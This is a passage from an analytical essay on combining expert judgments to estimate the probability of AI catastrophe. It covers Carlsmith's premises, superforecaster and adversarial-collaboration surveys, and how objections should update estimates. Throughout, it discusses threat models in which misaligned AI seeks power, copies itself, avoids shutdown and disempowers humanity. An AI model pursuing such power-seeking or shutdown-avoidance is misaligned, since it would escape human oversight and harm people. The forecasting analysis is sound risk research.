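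The rule is hard to follow. As Yudkowsky says, people change their minds much less when they imagine a surprise than when they experience one. In the example about institutions, the specialist on the third failure has to move from 50% to 76% by imagining two events that haven't happened. With longer chains, the right answers get close to the extremes, and writing down 95% several times in a row feels reckless. One commenter on the reviews pointed out that it shouldn't feel that way, because giving a step 100% has the same effect as leaving it off the list, and people don't consider a short list reckless.

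Carlsmith replies to Soares that some arguments really do depend on many things happening, and a good list of premises shows how many. He thinks that anything that would make several premises true together should be a premise itself. Silver, for example, could have asked how likely it was that Trump was a very effective campaigner. Carlsmith suggests a few common causes for AI catastrophe, including a sudden jump in what AI can do and general incompetence in civilization's response. He doubts that the difficulty of alignment has much to do with how soon APS systems arrive, but those two premises could still be linked in a person's beliefs. If Yudkowsky turned out to be right about one, Carlsmith would trust him more on the other.

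### Listing what survival requires

Soares has another objection, which better conditioning wouldn't answer. Carlsmith lists what must happen for a catastrophe, so every additional doubt lowers the estimated probability of one. Soares thinks survival is what depends on several things going right. For example, he says humanity might need at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem, and a research culture that handles it competently. Someone trying to be suitably uncertain might give these 50%, 75% and 60%. They multiply to a 22.5% chance of survival, so the same caution that gave Carlsmith a low probability of catastrophe gives 77.5% here.

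Carlsmith found this helpful but replied that the result depends mostly on whether humanity needs all three. It might survive with less than 20 years, or a mediocre research community might solve an easy version of the problem. If humanity survives in even 30% of the futures where at least one of the three is missing, its overall chance of survival rises from 22.5% to about 46%.

Carlsmith's own list does better on the same test. Almost any AI takeover scenario includes enormous damage and then a loss of human power, so those premises are close to strictly necessary. The premises about incentives and alignment difficulty are less so, because a company could release a dangerous system by accident, or people could get alignment wrong even if it were easy. Carlsmith accepts that his list misses such cases but doesn't think they make up most of the risk.

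Lifland's review gives another reason to agree with Soares. Lifland thinks Carlsmith's premises lead readers to ask whether a particular system would take over, when safety requires that no developer ever releases one that does. If 20 developers each had an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, there would be a 64% chance that at least one of them caused one.

But that calculation can mislead too. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* warns that listing many ways for something to happen can push an estimate too high, just as listing many requirements can push it too low. If the 20 developers all use the same safety method, and it works for either all of them or none, the chance of catastrophe is still only 5%. A shared cause of failure raises the chance that all the developers fail but lowers the chance that at least one does.

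### Froolow's simulation

So far each premise has had a single probability, but nobody is sure what those probabilities should be. A health economist who writes as Froolow tried to account for this uncertainty in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an entry in an essay contest. He surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves experts to some degree. His questions followed Carlsmith's premises, except that they assumed artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work, gets built at some point, and they separated out cases in which someone deliberately orders it to do something catastrophic. The outcome in question was an AI that escapes control and permanently disempowers humanity.

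When he asked for the total directly, the typical answer was 23%. The product of the typical answers for the separate steps was again lower, at 18.7%.

He then borrowed a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used to study why humans haven't met any aliens. A computer picked one respondent's answer at random for each step and multiplied the answers together, repeating this 5,000 times. The risk was below 3% in slightly more than half of the runs, and 50% or more in about 5% of them. His headline figure was 1.6%.

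The results lean towards low risk because one very low probability makes the whole product low, and no high probability on another step can offset it. If four steps have a probability of 60% and a fifth has 10%, the product is about 1%, and adding a sixth step at 100% leaves it unchanged. Froolow concludes that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is under 3%.

However, the simple mean of his simulation was about 9.6%, six times his headline figure of 1.6%. He got the lower figure by taking the geometric mean of the odds, which multiplies them together and takes a root, and this gives very small values a lot of influence. Suppose a fair coin decides whether the world has a 40% risk or a 0.1% risk. The probability of catastrophe is then about 20%, the average of the two, but the geometric mean of the odds gives 2.5%. His results have the same problem, because the 5% of runs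 with a risk of at least 50% contribute at least 2.5 percentage points to the probability of catastrophe, which is already more than 1.6%.

Geometric means can be reasonable for pooling different people's forecasts. Froolow, however, cares more about the spread of results than about any average. He compares the situation to buying a house in a neighbourhood where one bad electrician did some of the wiring. The average risk of fire might be 10% a year, but a buyer who learns that each house has a risk of either 1% or 50% should find out who wired theirs before deciding on insurance. This is good advice for planning, but the overall probability of catastrophe implied by the simulation is still closer to 10% than to 2%.

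The mean also has a problem, because the computer mixed different people's answers. Froolow calls the method "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters". One reader imagined an optimist who gives all six steps 10% and a pessimist who gives them all 99%. Multiplying each person's answers gives about one in a million and 94%, which average to 47%. If a computer instead picks the probability for each step from one of them at random, the average falls to 2.6%. Nearly all of those runs combine optimism about some steps with pessimism about others, a view that neither person holds.

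Some of Carlsmith's reviewers are a little like this. Kokotajlo gave a higher number than Carlsmith for every premise, while Garfinkel and Aschenbrenner never gave a higher one. Wallace and the software engineer don't fit the pattern, so the correlation is far from perfect.

Froolow checked how much mixing different respondents' answers mattered in his survey by multiplying each respondent's own answers together. The geometric mean rose from 1.6% to 2.3%, and the simple mean rose from 9.6% to 17.3%, though missing answers account for some of the difference. He thought this change was tolerable when people disagree by factors of ten or more. That is fair for the geometric mean, but the simple mean probability of catastrophe nearly doubled.

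### Asking for linked estimates

Risk analysts in other industries have long had to combine judgments about linked events, and some of their methods would help here. Murray, Barrett and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit, adapt these methods to AI in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025). They have mostly tested their approach on the risk of criminals and governments using AI for cyberattacks.

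They first fix a scenario, which specifies the attacker, the target and the kind of attack. Their categories allow 560 combinations, from which they pick a few representative ones. Experts then estimate each step of the attack, assuming the earlier steps succeeded. Sharing a scenario makes the experts less likely to have different events in mind, as the political scientist and the engineers did.

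Dividing the attack into smaller steps makes each one easier to judge, but Murray and colleagues warn against making the steps too small. Experts may each imagine a different way of carrying out very small steps, so the combined estimate may describe an attack that couldn't happen. Murray and colleagues also avoid steps that would count the same cause of failure twice.

If several steps have a common cause, such as the attacker's skill, the model includes it as a separate item. The computer first chooses a skill level, then works out the later steps using that level. In the institutions example, each specialist would estimate how likely the failure they were asked about is if institutions are competent, and how likely it is if they aren't. The specialists would answer 20% and 80%, and the model would give 26% without anyone having to imagine that the earlier failures had happened.

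The experts make their estimates alone, discuss them, and then revise them. Superforecasters join the discussions to question the experts' reasons. When the computer combines the results, each run uses only one expert's answers, so a pessimist's answers stay together. This avoids the mixing in Froolow's simulation, but every expert has to estimate every step, including the ones they know least about. Murray and colleagues therefore look for people who know both AI and the kind of attack in question. Such people are rare, and a single model can take them up to a month of part-time work.

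In one test of the expert review, the researchers secretly changed three of the twelve probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity expert, along with the reasons for them. He objected to all three. The result is encouraging, but the test involved only one person, in a field with many past incidents to compare the numbers with.

The models leave out some of the dependence between their parts. Easier attacks should attract more attackers, for example, but the models treat the number of attackers and their chance of success as independent. They also omit routes to harm that nobody has listed. Murray and colleagues want to extend the method to loss of control to AI, but their cyberattack models forecast about a year ahead and start from how often attacks succeed without AI. Loss of control has no such baseline, so the experts would have to supply nearly all the numbers themselves.

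## Whether one subquestion decides the whole

Combining specialists' answers would be much easier if only one premise were in serious doubt. If everyone agreed about AI except on how hard alignment is, alignment researchers would in effect be the experts on the probability of catastrophe, and they wouldn't need to consult a historian or an economist. Several prominent writers on AI do think that one issue matters far more than the rest, but they disagree about which one.

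### When a crux is decisive

A crux is a subquestion whose answer would considerably change someone's view of the whole question. Whether alignment difficulty is a crux for someone depends on what they expect to follow from each answer:

P(catastrophe) = P(hard) × P(catastrophe if hard) + P(easy) × P(catastrophe if easy)

Suppose a pessimist thinks catastrophe is 95% likely if alignment is hard and 2% likely if it is easy. An alignment researcher convinces her to raise her probability that it is hard from 10% to 60%. Her probability of catastrophe rises from 11% to 58%. An optimist hears the same researcher and also moves from 10% to 60% on alignment being hard. But he expects people to shut down nearly any dangerous system in time, so he thinks catastrophe is 5% likely if alignment is hard and 2% likely if it is easy. His probability of catastrophe rises from 2.3% to 3.8%.

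Alignment researchers would be experts on the whole question only if the pessimist were roughly right, so that catastrophe was nearly certain if alignment was hard and nearly impossible otherwise. In Carlsmith's argument, this would require probabilities near 100% for the other five premises and near 0% for every route to catastrophe that bypasses alignment difficulty. Alignment researchers can't establish probabilities that extreme from their own evidence.

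One subquestion can explain a disagreement more easily than it can decide the whole question. If two people assign the same probability to every premise except alignment difficulty, whatever those probabilities are, any difference in their totals must come from alignment difficulty, and research on it could bring them to agree. But if both had wrongly assumed that governments had a 50% chance of regaining control, they would then agree on the wrong total.

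### Rival candidates

Yudkowsky and Soares think alignment decides the question. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they claim that if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods and understanding like today's, everyone on Earth will die. The later premises matter very little in their view, because they think humanity has already lost once a misaligned superintelligence exists.

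Even so, their side's figures depend on politics. MIRI, their institute, calls extinction the default outcome if governments don't halt development, and its research leaders put the probability above 90% without an aggressive policy response. To get an unconditional probability of extinction, one still has to estimate how likely that response is. Reviewing the book in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) also finds more than one open question in the argument.

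Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, focus on the pace of human and organisational change. They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think people and organisations will adapt more slowly, which will limit how fast society is transformed. For example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but new drugs would still need years of clinical trials unless someone reformed the trials too. Two of the three had already compared AI to electricity and the internet in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*.

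Kapoor and colleagues don't turn this into a probability of catastrophe, but slow adoption is relevant to that probability because it would give people more time to notice and correct failures. It would help less if a system caused a disaster from inside the company that built it, before anyone else had adopted it. Kapoor and colleagues also want many kinds of defence against AI risks, with alignment as only one of them, and think society's resilience should become central.

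LeCun puts more weight on society's ability to resist. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) reconstructs his argument from an interview on the Lex Fridman podcast. He expects people to have AI assistants that block manipulation by hostile AI, as spam filters block junk mail. He also says that countermeasures have followed technological breakthroughs throughout history, and that AI breakthroughs spread too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead. Yampolskiy said on the same podcast that there are no second chances with existential risks.

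Each candidate subquestion looks decisive mainly to people who have already made up their minds about the others. Kapoor and colleagues observe that questions about organisations and regulation are moot for people who expect an all-powerful superintelligence to transform society by itself. Similarly, alignment seems less urgent to someone who is confident that society would contain a misaligned system.

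If people disagreed about only one subquestion, they would probably all name it as the crux. They name different cruxes, which is some evidence that their disagreement doesn't come from a single subquestion. This evidence isn't strong, because people may emphasise the issue they have studied most or the one they think others neglect. Comparing the probabilities they give for each premise is a better test.

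### The superforecasters' premises

Good Judgment, a forecasting company, asked superforecasters to review Carlsmith's report and estimate the probability of each of his premises. They worked alone at first, then questioned each other's views and gave their final forecasts in May 2023. The table compares their medians with Carlsmith's original figures. As before, each probability is conditional on the earlier premises being true.

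| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Superforecasters' figure divided by Carlsmith's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 80% | 1.23 |
| Incentives | 80% | 90% | 1.13 |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 58% | 1.45 |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 25% | 0.38 |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5% | 0.125 |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 0.42 |
| Product | 5.1% | 0.21% | 0.04 |

The superforecasters gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith for the first three premises, which roughly doubles the product. Their probabilities for the last three reduce it by a factor of about 49, including a factor of eight from disempowerment alone.

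They think alignment is more likely to be hard than Carlsmith does, so if that decided the whole question, they would be more worried than he is. They are less worried because they disagree with him about how much damage dangerous systems would do once in use, whether people would regain control, and how bad it would be if people didn't. These are mostly political and ethical questions, and training in AI engineering gives little help with them.

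Disempowerment is the premise closest to being a single crux, but it doesn't explain the whole gap between the superforecasters and Carlsmith. If the superforecasters adopted his 40% for that premise and kept their other figures, their product would rise from 0.21% to 1.7%, still a third of his.

The ratios also overstate the difference, because the superforecasters' direct estimate of 1% for the whole argument is a fifth of Carlsmith's figure, not a twenty-fifth.

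It is also unclear how much of the disagreement about disempowerment is political. People's chances of regaining control depend on how capable the systems are, and Carlsmith's definition of APS systems covers everything from slightly better than the best humans to vastly better. A forecaster who pictured the weaker kind might write 5% for a technical reason, and the number alone wouldn't show whether the reason was technical or political.

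### A search for cruxes

The Forecasting Research Institute looked for cruxes more directly after its 2022 tournament, in which experts and superforecasters disagreed about AI. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the follow-up, an adversarial collaboration in which people who disagreed worked together to find out why. The journal *Risk Analysis* published a version in December 2025 as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*.

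The project brought together 22 people for eight weeks in April and May 2023. Eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The other eleven were concerned about AI, mostly safety researchers or generalist researchers who knew the subject. They argued on an online forum and held one-to-one video calls in which each person tried to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

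The concerned and sceptical groups estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed this to governments and the public taking AI risk more seriously, which had little to do with the sceptics' arguments.

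Each group could summarise the other's main arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain why they ended up more than a hundredfold apart. Ethics can't explain much of the gap either. A permanent loss of human control counted as a catastrophe only if it also led to extinction or collapse, so participants didn't have to judge how good a world run by machines would be.

Rosenberg and colleagues used two measures to look for the cause. **Value of information** is how much someone expects the answer to a question to change their own probability, weighted by how likely each answer is. In the report's example, Alice thinks there is a 20% chance of existential catastrophe and a 35% chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. If it does, she will raise her probability of catastrophe to 28%, and if it doesn't, she will lower it to 15.7%.

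They measured these changes on a logarithmic scale, where going from 0.1% to 0.2% can count for more than going from 15% to 18%. On this scale, Alice's question is worth about 2% as much to her as learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen, which was typical of the concerned group's best questions.

**Value of discrimination** is how much two people expect an answer to reduce their disagreement. In the report's example, Alice puts the probability of extinction at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%. Both think that an enormous AI-driven economic boom by 2030 would mean a 90% chance of extinction, and that the danger would be tiny without one. But Alice gives the boom a 1% chance, while Bob gives it 44%. By 2030 they will know whether it happened and almost all their disagreement will disappear, so the only expert they need before then is one who can predict economic growth.

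None of the real questions came close to this. The best crux for 2030 was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would conclude that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down in the real world. For the typical pair of opponents, whom the report calls Blake and Yael, the answer would narrow the gap of 22.7 percentage points by about 1.2 points.

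Blake, a sceptic, started at 0.2% and would barely move either way. Yael started at 22.9% and would go up to 30.5% if testers found these abilities and down to 19.4% if they didn't, so finding them would make the two disagree more. The expected gap shrinks because both think a negative result is more likely, and a negative result would make Yael less worried. The 1.2-point figure comes from the logarithmic scale, and a simple weighted average of the two possible gaps gives a reduction of about one point.

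The two groups also had different cruxes. Many of the concerned group's most informative questions were about alignment, though war between major powers also ranked highly. The sceptics cared more about whether anyone would develop technology capable of killing everyone, and whether AI would seek power in practice, for example by swinging an election on its own initiative.

The median forecast in both the concerned and sceptical groups was a 5% chance that, by 2030, there would be a theoretical solution to alignment that most people who had thought about it carefully expected to work. If that happened, the median concerned participant would cut their probability of catastrophe from 25% to 2%, but the median sceptic wouldn't change theirs. Alignment researchers couldn't settle this disagreement about how much a solution would affect the probability of catastrophe.

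Economists would also have had trouble settling the dispute, because even a perfect forecast of economic growth would have left the participants arguing about catastrophe. The groups disagreed strongly about whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2070. The concerned group's median probability was 43% and the sceptics' was 2%. Ten participants said such growth would raise the risk of catastrophe, eight said it would lower it and four said it would make no difference. Some thought the growth would show that people could control powerful AI, while others saw it as a sign of dangerous systems to come.

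These results don't rule out a single crux that nobody can settle by 2030. The participants mostly considered one near-term question at a time, so several surprising answers together might have moved them further. The sceptics also started so low that they couldn't expect to move much. Someone at 0.1% can't consistently believe they have more than a 10% chance of later reaching 1%. With only 22 people, the rankings of many questions could also have come out differently by chance.

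### Agreement over a thousand years

The two groups' estimates were much closer when Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a wider range of harms over the next thousand years. These included extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in average well-being below 4 out of 10. The concerned group's median probability that AI would cause at least one of them was 40%, and the sceptics' was 30%.

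The two groups expected the harm at different times. The concerned group gave it a 35% chance of happening before 2100, 3% in the following century and 1% in the rest of the period. The sceptics gave 7.6%, 12% and 20% for the same periods. The superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's premises were also more worried about the longer run. They put 1% on his whole argument by 2070, but 6% on existential catastrophe from out-of-control AI by 2200 if artificial general intelligence arrived by 2070.

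This makes timing a serious candidate for the main crux. Both groups in the collaboration thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at the thinking involved in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. But the concerned group's median estimate for when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics expected robots to lag behind, some important tasks to still require people, and companies and governments to adopt AI slowly or not at all. Kapoor and colleagues hold a similar view.

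Yet the 40% and the 30% describe different dangers. The concerned group gave a 12% chance that AI would intentionally cause human extinction before 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.02%. But the sceptics were more worried than the concerned group about people misusing AI in ways that made life much worse. So even if the two groups agreed on the timing, they would still disagree about whether AI systems would want to harm people and whether those systems could kill everyone.

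### Causes, values and worldviews

Rosenberg and colleagues needed participants' time to find out where the participants disagreed. Koçak and colleagues tried to find disagreements without interviewing anyone, using language models to analyse what guests had said about AI in 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast. They compared optimistic arguments about existential risk with pessimistic ones from different speakers and looked for "root" disagreements, which don't depend on any other disagreement between the two arguments.

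About 40% of the roots were beliefs about causes, 26% were forecasts and 19% were claims about present facts. Only 11% were about values, fewer than the researchers expected given how often values came up in the arguments. This fits the superforecasters' figures, in which the partly ethical catastrophe premise accounts for a fairly small share of the gap.

The typical pair of opposing arguments had only one or two root disagreements, so a single root disagreement might explain many individual disputes, but which one it was varied from pair to pair. LeCun and Yampolskiy had three: whether capabilities would grow gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, whether good AI systems could make a catastrophic failure recoverable, and whether the history of countermeasures applies to irreversible disasters. An AI researcher could help most with the question about capabilities, and a historian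 with the one about countermeasures.

Calling a disagreement causal therefore doesn't identify the right expert, because causal beliefs can be about neural networks or about parliaments. It is also uncertain how rare moral disagreement is. Speakers often leave their values unstated, so the models had to infer more than 40% of the value judgments in the arguments. Podcast guests also may not be typical of people who disagree about AI.

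Rosenberg and colleagues think some of the disagreement has little to do with AI. The sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group pointed out that when a more intelligent species arrives, less intelligent ones often die out, as large mammals did on most continents after humans appeared. The concerned group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps. Attitudes like these can affect someone's answers to every premise, so they may explain more of the disagreement than any one subquestion. They also don't fall within any one specialty.

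They also affect which specialists people listen to. For each group, the most informative question that would be settled by 2030 was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. The sceptics would pay most attention to superforecasters, and the concerned group to five named alignment researchers. If at least three of those researchers halved their estimates of the risk, the median concerned participant's probability of catastrophe would fall to 6%, but the median sceptic's wouldn't move. One sceptic wrote of the researchers, "They seem to think very differently to me."

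## How far an objection to one step should move the whole estimate

An integrator who trusts a specialist still has to work out how much the specialist's objection should change her overall estimate. If an alignment researcher persuades her that alignment is easier than she thought, her probability of catastrophe should fall, but usually not by the same proportion as her probability that alignment fails. The size of the change depends on which claim the researcher disputes, how far she defers to him, what else in her estimate relies on that claim, and how likely she is to have made the same mistake elsewhere.

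### One objection, step by step

Suppose she uses Carlsmith's original figures, which give a 5.1% chance of catastrophe from power-seeking AI. She thinks other routes, such as people using AI to make new weapons, have a 3% chance of causing a catastrophe. If the routes are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (0.949 × 0.97), or about 8%. The alignment researcher then tells her that the figure for alignment difficulty should be 10%, not 40%.

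She should first check that they mean the same thing. Carlsmith expects it to be very hard to build a capable system that would never seek power in unintended ways under any circumstances. He is much less sure that it will be hard to build one that behaves well in the circumstances it will actually meet, where people may monitor it and limit its abilities. His 40% estimate is about this practical kind of alignment, so a proof that perfect alignment is impossible would do little to raise it.

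Next she decides how much to defer to the researcher, meaning how far to move towards his figure because of who he is, apart from his arguments. He probably knows more than she does about how training shapes a system's goals, but the premise also depends on what companies are tempted to release. Even expertise that sounds relevant can be a poor guide, as experience with conventional explosives was to the atomic bomb. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, recalls that Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry at Annapolis, told President Truman that the bomb would never go off, "and I speak as an expert in explosives".

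The table shows what different amounts of deference do to her total.

| Weight on the researcher's view | Alignment difficulty | Power-seeking route | Total, with other routes at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 5.1% | 8.0% |
| Half | 25% | 3.2% | 6.1% |
| Full | 10% | 1.3% | 4.2% |

With full deference, a 75% cut in one factor cuts the total by about 47%, because the other routes keep their 3%.

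She also has to check that those routes avoid the disputed step. If they all needed alignment to be hard too, their 3% would fall to 0.75% and the total to about 2%. But some dangers become more likely if alignment is easy, such as an obedient system helping someone make a weapon that kills everyone. On Carlsmith's figures, the objection raises the probability that APS systems are feasible, in demand and easy to align from 31% to 47%. If 3% of those futures ended in this kind of catastrophe, the objection would add back about half a percentage point.

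Carlsmith adds only a little to his estimate for power-seeking that doesn't fit his premises, and he says he would feel "a lot less worried", at least for the next half-century, if he learned that one or more of them were false. His total excludes catastrophes in which AI gives the wrong people too much power, so someone could agree with all his numbers and still put a higher probability on catastrophe by other routes.

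Finally, the integrator should ask why her 40% was wrong. If she misread a technical paper, only the premises that relied on it are in doubt. If she got it from friends who are nearly all worried about AI, they have probably influenced her other numbers too. Lowering high-impact failures from 65% to 50%, disempowerment from 40% to 30%, and the other routes from 3% to 2% would reduce her total again, from 4.2% to about 2.7%. But one overestimate isn't enough reason to lower everything. The superforecasters, for example, thought Carlsmith was too low on three premises and too high on the other three.

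### Thorstad's near-zero figure

When Thorstad reviewed Carlsmith's report, he gave the premise about alignment difficulty a probability of only 0.1%. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, he challenges the premise's reliance on instrumental convergence. A leading statement of that thesis says that certain things would help agents achieve a wide range of goals, and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. Thorstad points out that the second claim doesn't automatically follow from the first. For example, most people don't rob banks, even though a million stolen dollars would help most of them achieve their goals.

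Accepting this criticism removes a reason to think alignment is hard, but it doesn't give a reason to think alignment is easy. An integrator should return to the figure she would have given without the thesis. That figure could be very low if she had no other reason to expect machines to seek power. But if she thinks training might reward power-seeking directly, 0.1% is much too low.

If she gives Thorstad's figure and Carlsmith's equal weight, alignment difficulty becomes 20% and the total 5.5%, not far below the 6.1% she got with the researcher's 10%. Thorstad's figure is a hundredth of the researcher's, but both are so far below Carlsmith's 40% that the average hardly changes. If she took the geometric mean of the odds, as Froolow did, alignment difficulty would fall to 2.5% and the total to 3.3%. The simple average makes more sense if she thinks Thorstad and Carlsmith each have an even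 chance of being right.

She should also avoid counting the objection twice. The later premises already assume that alignment is hard, which means that the systems people are tempted to deploy would seek power. Doubts about instrumental convergence therefore give her much less reason to lower the probabilities of those premises too, so Thorstad's 0.5% for disempowerment needs separate support.

### Nanotechnology as a means of harm

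In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, Eric Drexler imagined molecular assemblers, tiny machines that could build almost anything by positioning molecules precisely. He warned that assemblers able to copy themselves would threaten life on Earth. Richard Smalley, who had won a Nobel Prize in chemistry, thought such machines were impossible. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduces their exchange of letters on the question.

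Smalley had objected that an assembler's fingers would be too fat and too sticky to control individual atoms. Drexler replied that he had never proposed fingers, and that enzymes work without them. Smalley then asked how enzymes, which work in water, could make steel or silicon. Drexler answered that his design had no enzymes either, and "no swarms of roaming, replicating nanobots". He described a factory, with computers and conveyors, that could build more factories. Smalley thought its tools would still have to be much like enzymes, because pushing two molecules together usually produces the wrong reaction.

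Smalley's argument about fingers applied to a design that Drexler didn't defend, so it shouldn't have changed anyone's estimate of the danger by much. His broader objection was more serious. Drexler was right that a factory also raises questions of systems engineering, but good engineering can't make the factory work if the reactions don't, and a chemist's opinion about the reactions deserves a lot of weight.

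Even so, the dispute concerned only one technology and some of its dangers. Open Philanthropy found little consensus on whether atomically precise manufacturing is feasible. It thought the technology would probably make new weapons easier to develop and cheaper to produce. It treated self-replicating machines that consume the Earth's resources as a separate concern, and a design without roaming nanobots mainly reduces that danger.

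The same technology later appeared in arguments about AI. Yudkowsky described a superintelligence that builds bacteria-sized machines, spreads them through the atmosphere and into people's blood, and has them strike at a set time. *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, by a computational physicist, reviews the progress of research on such machines. The main project's goal was to have commercial nanofactories by 2030, but nearly all its work was theoretical. Its one experimental team spent ten months on diamond surfaces, got a few poorly resolved images and switched to silicon. This shows that the work is very hard for people. It is weaker evidence about what a superintelligence could do, though it suggests that one would need time for experiments.

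Yudkowsky offered the nanotechnology scenario as a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do, so rejecting it would still leave other means of harm. If nanotechnology has a 50% chance of letting a hostile AI kill everyone, and two other independent methods have chances of 30% and 20%, the chance that at least one works is 72%. Without nanotechnology, it is 44%. Carlsmith's estimate should move even less, because he lists many routes to power, including biological weapons, attacks on food and water, and selling people useful services.

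However, the other methods may be slower or easier to notice. If someone is nearly certain of extinction because they think everyone would die before anyone could react, they should lower their estimate by more than they would if the objection only ruled out one weapon.

### Economists' doubts about explosive growth

Most economists doubt forecasts that AI will raise economic growth to 30% a year or more. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists and other groups what would happen if AI surpassed people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. The economists expected annual growth of only about 3.5%. The experts' long-run forecasts differed mostly because they disagreed about the economic effects of capable AI, rather than about how fast AI would improve.

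Bottlenecks are a common reason for doubt. As *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) explains, rapid progress on some tasks can't sustain growth in the whole economy while other essential tasks lag behind. If an AI draws a building's plans in a second but people still have to lay the bricks, the building isn't finished much sooner.

In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) reply that bottlenecks don't prevent an explosion if automation advances fast enough. In their model, progress in one field makes research in others more productive, and a richer economy pays for more research. Growth accelerates without limit if these effects outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. In a simple simulation, this happens within six years if AI fully automates software research and 5% of the work in other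 sectors.

There is also some evidence about AI research itself. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites estimates that, in three subfields, each doubling of research effort has produced 1.2 to 1.9 doublings in the effective supply of research labour. Any figure above one means progress can speed itself up once AI does all the research. If the figures stayed that high and no other bottleneck appeared, AI progress would be ten times faster within about 18 months.

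But such a bottleneck might appear. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that a million AI researchers help only if they can usefully work at the same time. Some experiments have to wait for the results of others. If ways of dividing and coordinating research don't improve as fast as the number of researchers grows, a technological explosion could be slower or might not happen. Trammell still thinks an explosion is probable, but says this limit has barely been studied.

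Doubts about explosive economic growth matter less for the probability of catastrophe than they might seem to, because such growth isn't one of Carlsmith's premises and some pessimists don't expect it. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes Yudkowsky, who mainly expects the economy to keep growing by 5% a year until "everybody falls over dead". An economist could be right that growth won't be explosive without having said anything against Yudkowsky's scenario.

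Doubts about an explosion in AI capabilities are more relevant, because a slower pace gives people more time to learn from failures. Suppose an integrator gives such an explosion a 25% chance, and thinks disempowerment is 70% likely if it happens and 30% likely otherwise. Together these give Carlsmith's 40% for disempowerment. If Trammell persuades her to halve the chance of an explosion, her estimate for disempowerment falls to 35%, and her estimate for the whole power-seeking route falls from 5.1% to 4.5%, a drop of only about an eighth.

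### Replacing a refuted route

People who lose one argument for AI catastrophe often turn to another, which is reasonable if the new argument has its own evidence. Nielsen thinks many people wrongly dismiss the whole risk because they find a rogue superintelligence implausible. He is more worried that superintelligence will help people discover cheap ways of causing mass death, even if it does what its users want. He cites the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which tried to bring about the apocalypse and had enough sarin, by one historian's account, to kill over four million people. He also cites an engineered mousepox virus that killed every vaccinated mouse. This danger doesn't depend on AI seeking power. However, the examples are better evidence for mass death than for extinction, so the new argument needs its own probability estimate instead of reusing the old one.

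An objection to one step should normally still lower the total. In the worked example, if someone proved that power-seeking AI was impossible, the integrator would be left with the 3% from other routes. To stay at 8%, she would need new evidence that those routes were more than twice as likely as she had thought. It helps to write down each route's share before anyone objects.

Someone who thinks nanotechnology would make catastrophe more likely has to lower her estimate if she learns that nanotechnology is impossible. Suppose she puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%, thinks there is a 50% chance that nanotechnology is possible, and would raise her estimate to 25% if she learned that it was. Then she has to lower it to 15% if she learns that it isn't. If learning this wouldn't change her estimate, nanotechnology was only an illustration, and she holds the conclusion for some other reason.

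People may have good reason to expect a catastrophe even if they can't say how it would happen. A beginner playing a grandmaster can be confident of losing without knowing which moves will do it, and many people think about superintelligence in the same way. Their conclusion then depends on the general claim that a greater intelligence will find a way to win, and critics should be able to attack that claim directly. If the specific ways people suggest repeatedly fail under scrutiny, that should also count against the claim a little. Cowen argues in *Who are the real AI experts?* that opinions on AI usually rest on priors. If he is right, many lists of premises explain a belief that people already had, and refuting a premise won't change that belief much.

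Carlsmith notes that several writers have made a similar complaint about the field as a whole, that its arguments for AI catastrophe have shifted over time. He sees some of this, but says the central idea, that capable agents with bad objectives may have reasons to disempower people, has stayed fairly constant. He never considered a sudden jump in capabilities essential to it. That is a fair defence of the argument, but it doesn't justify leaving the probability estimate unchanged. Carlsmith himself thinks rapid progress would make failures harder to correct, so anyone who stops expecting it should become somewhat less worried.

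### Carlsmith's limited deference

The superforecasters objected to several steps of Carlsmith's argument at once and gave the whole argument a 1% probability. He moved his estimate only somewhat towards theirs. He said that their written arguments hadn't persuaded him much, that their record was less proven on long-range questions, and that he had already allowed for other thoughtful people being less worried. He also regarded the last premise, to which they gave 40% and he gave 95%, as substantially a matter of ethics.

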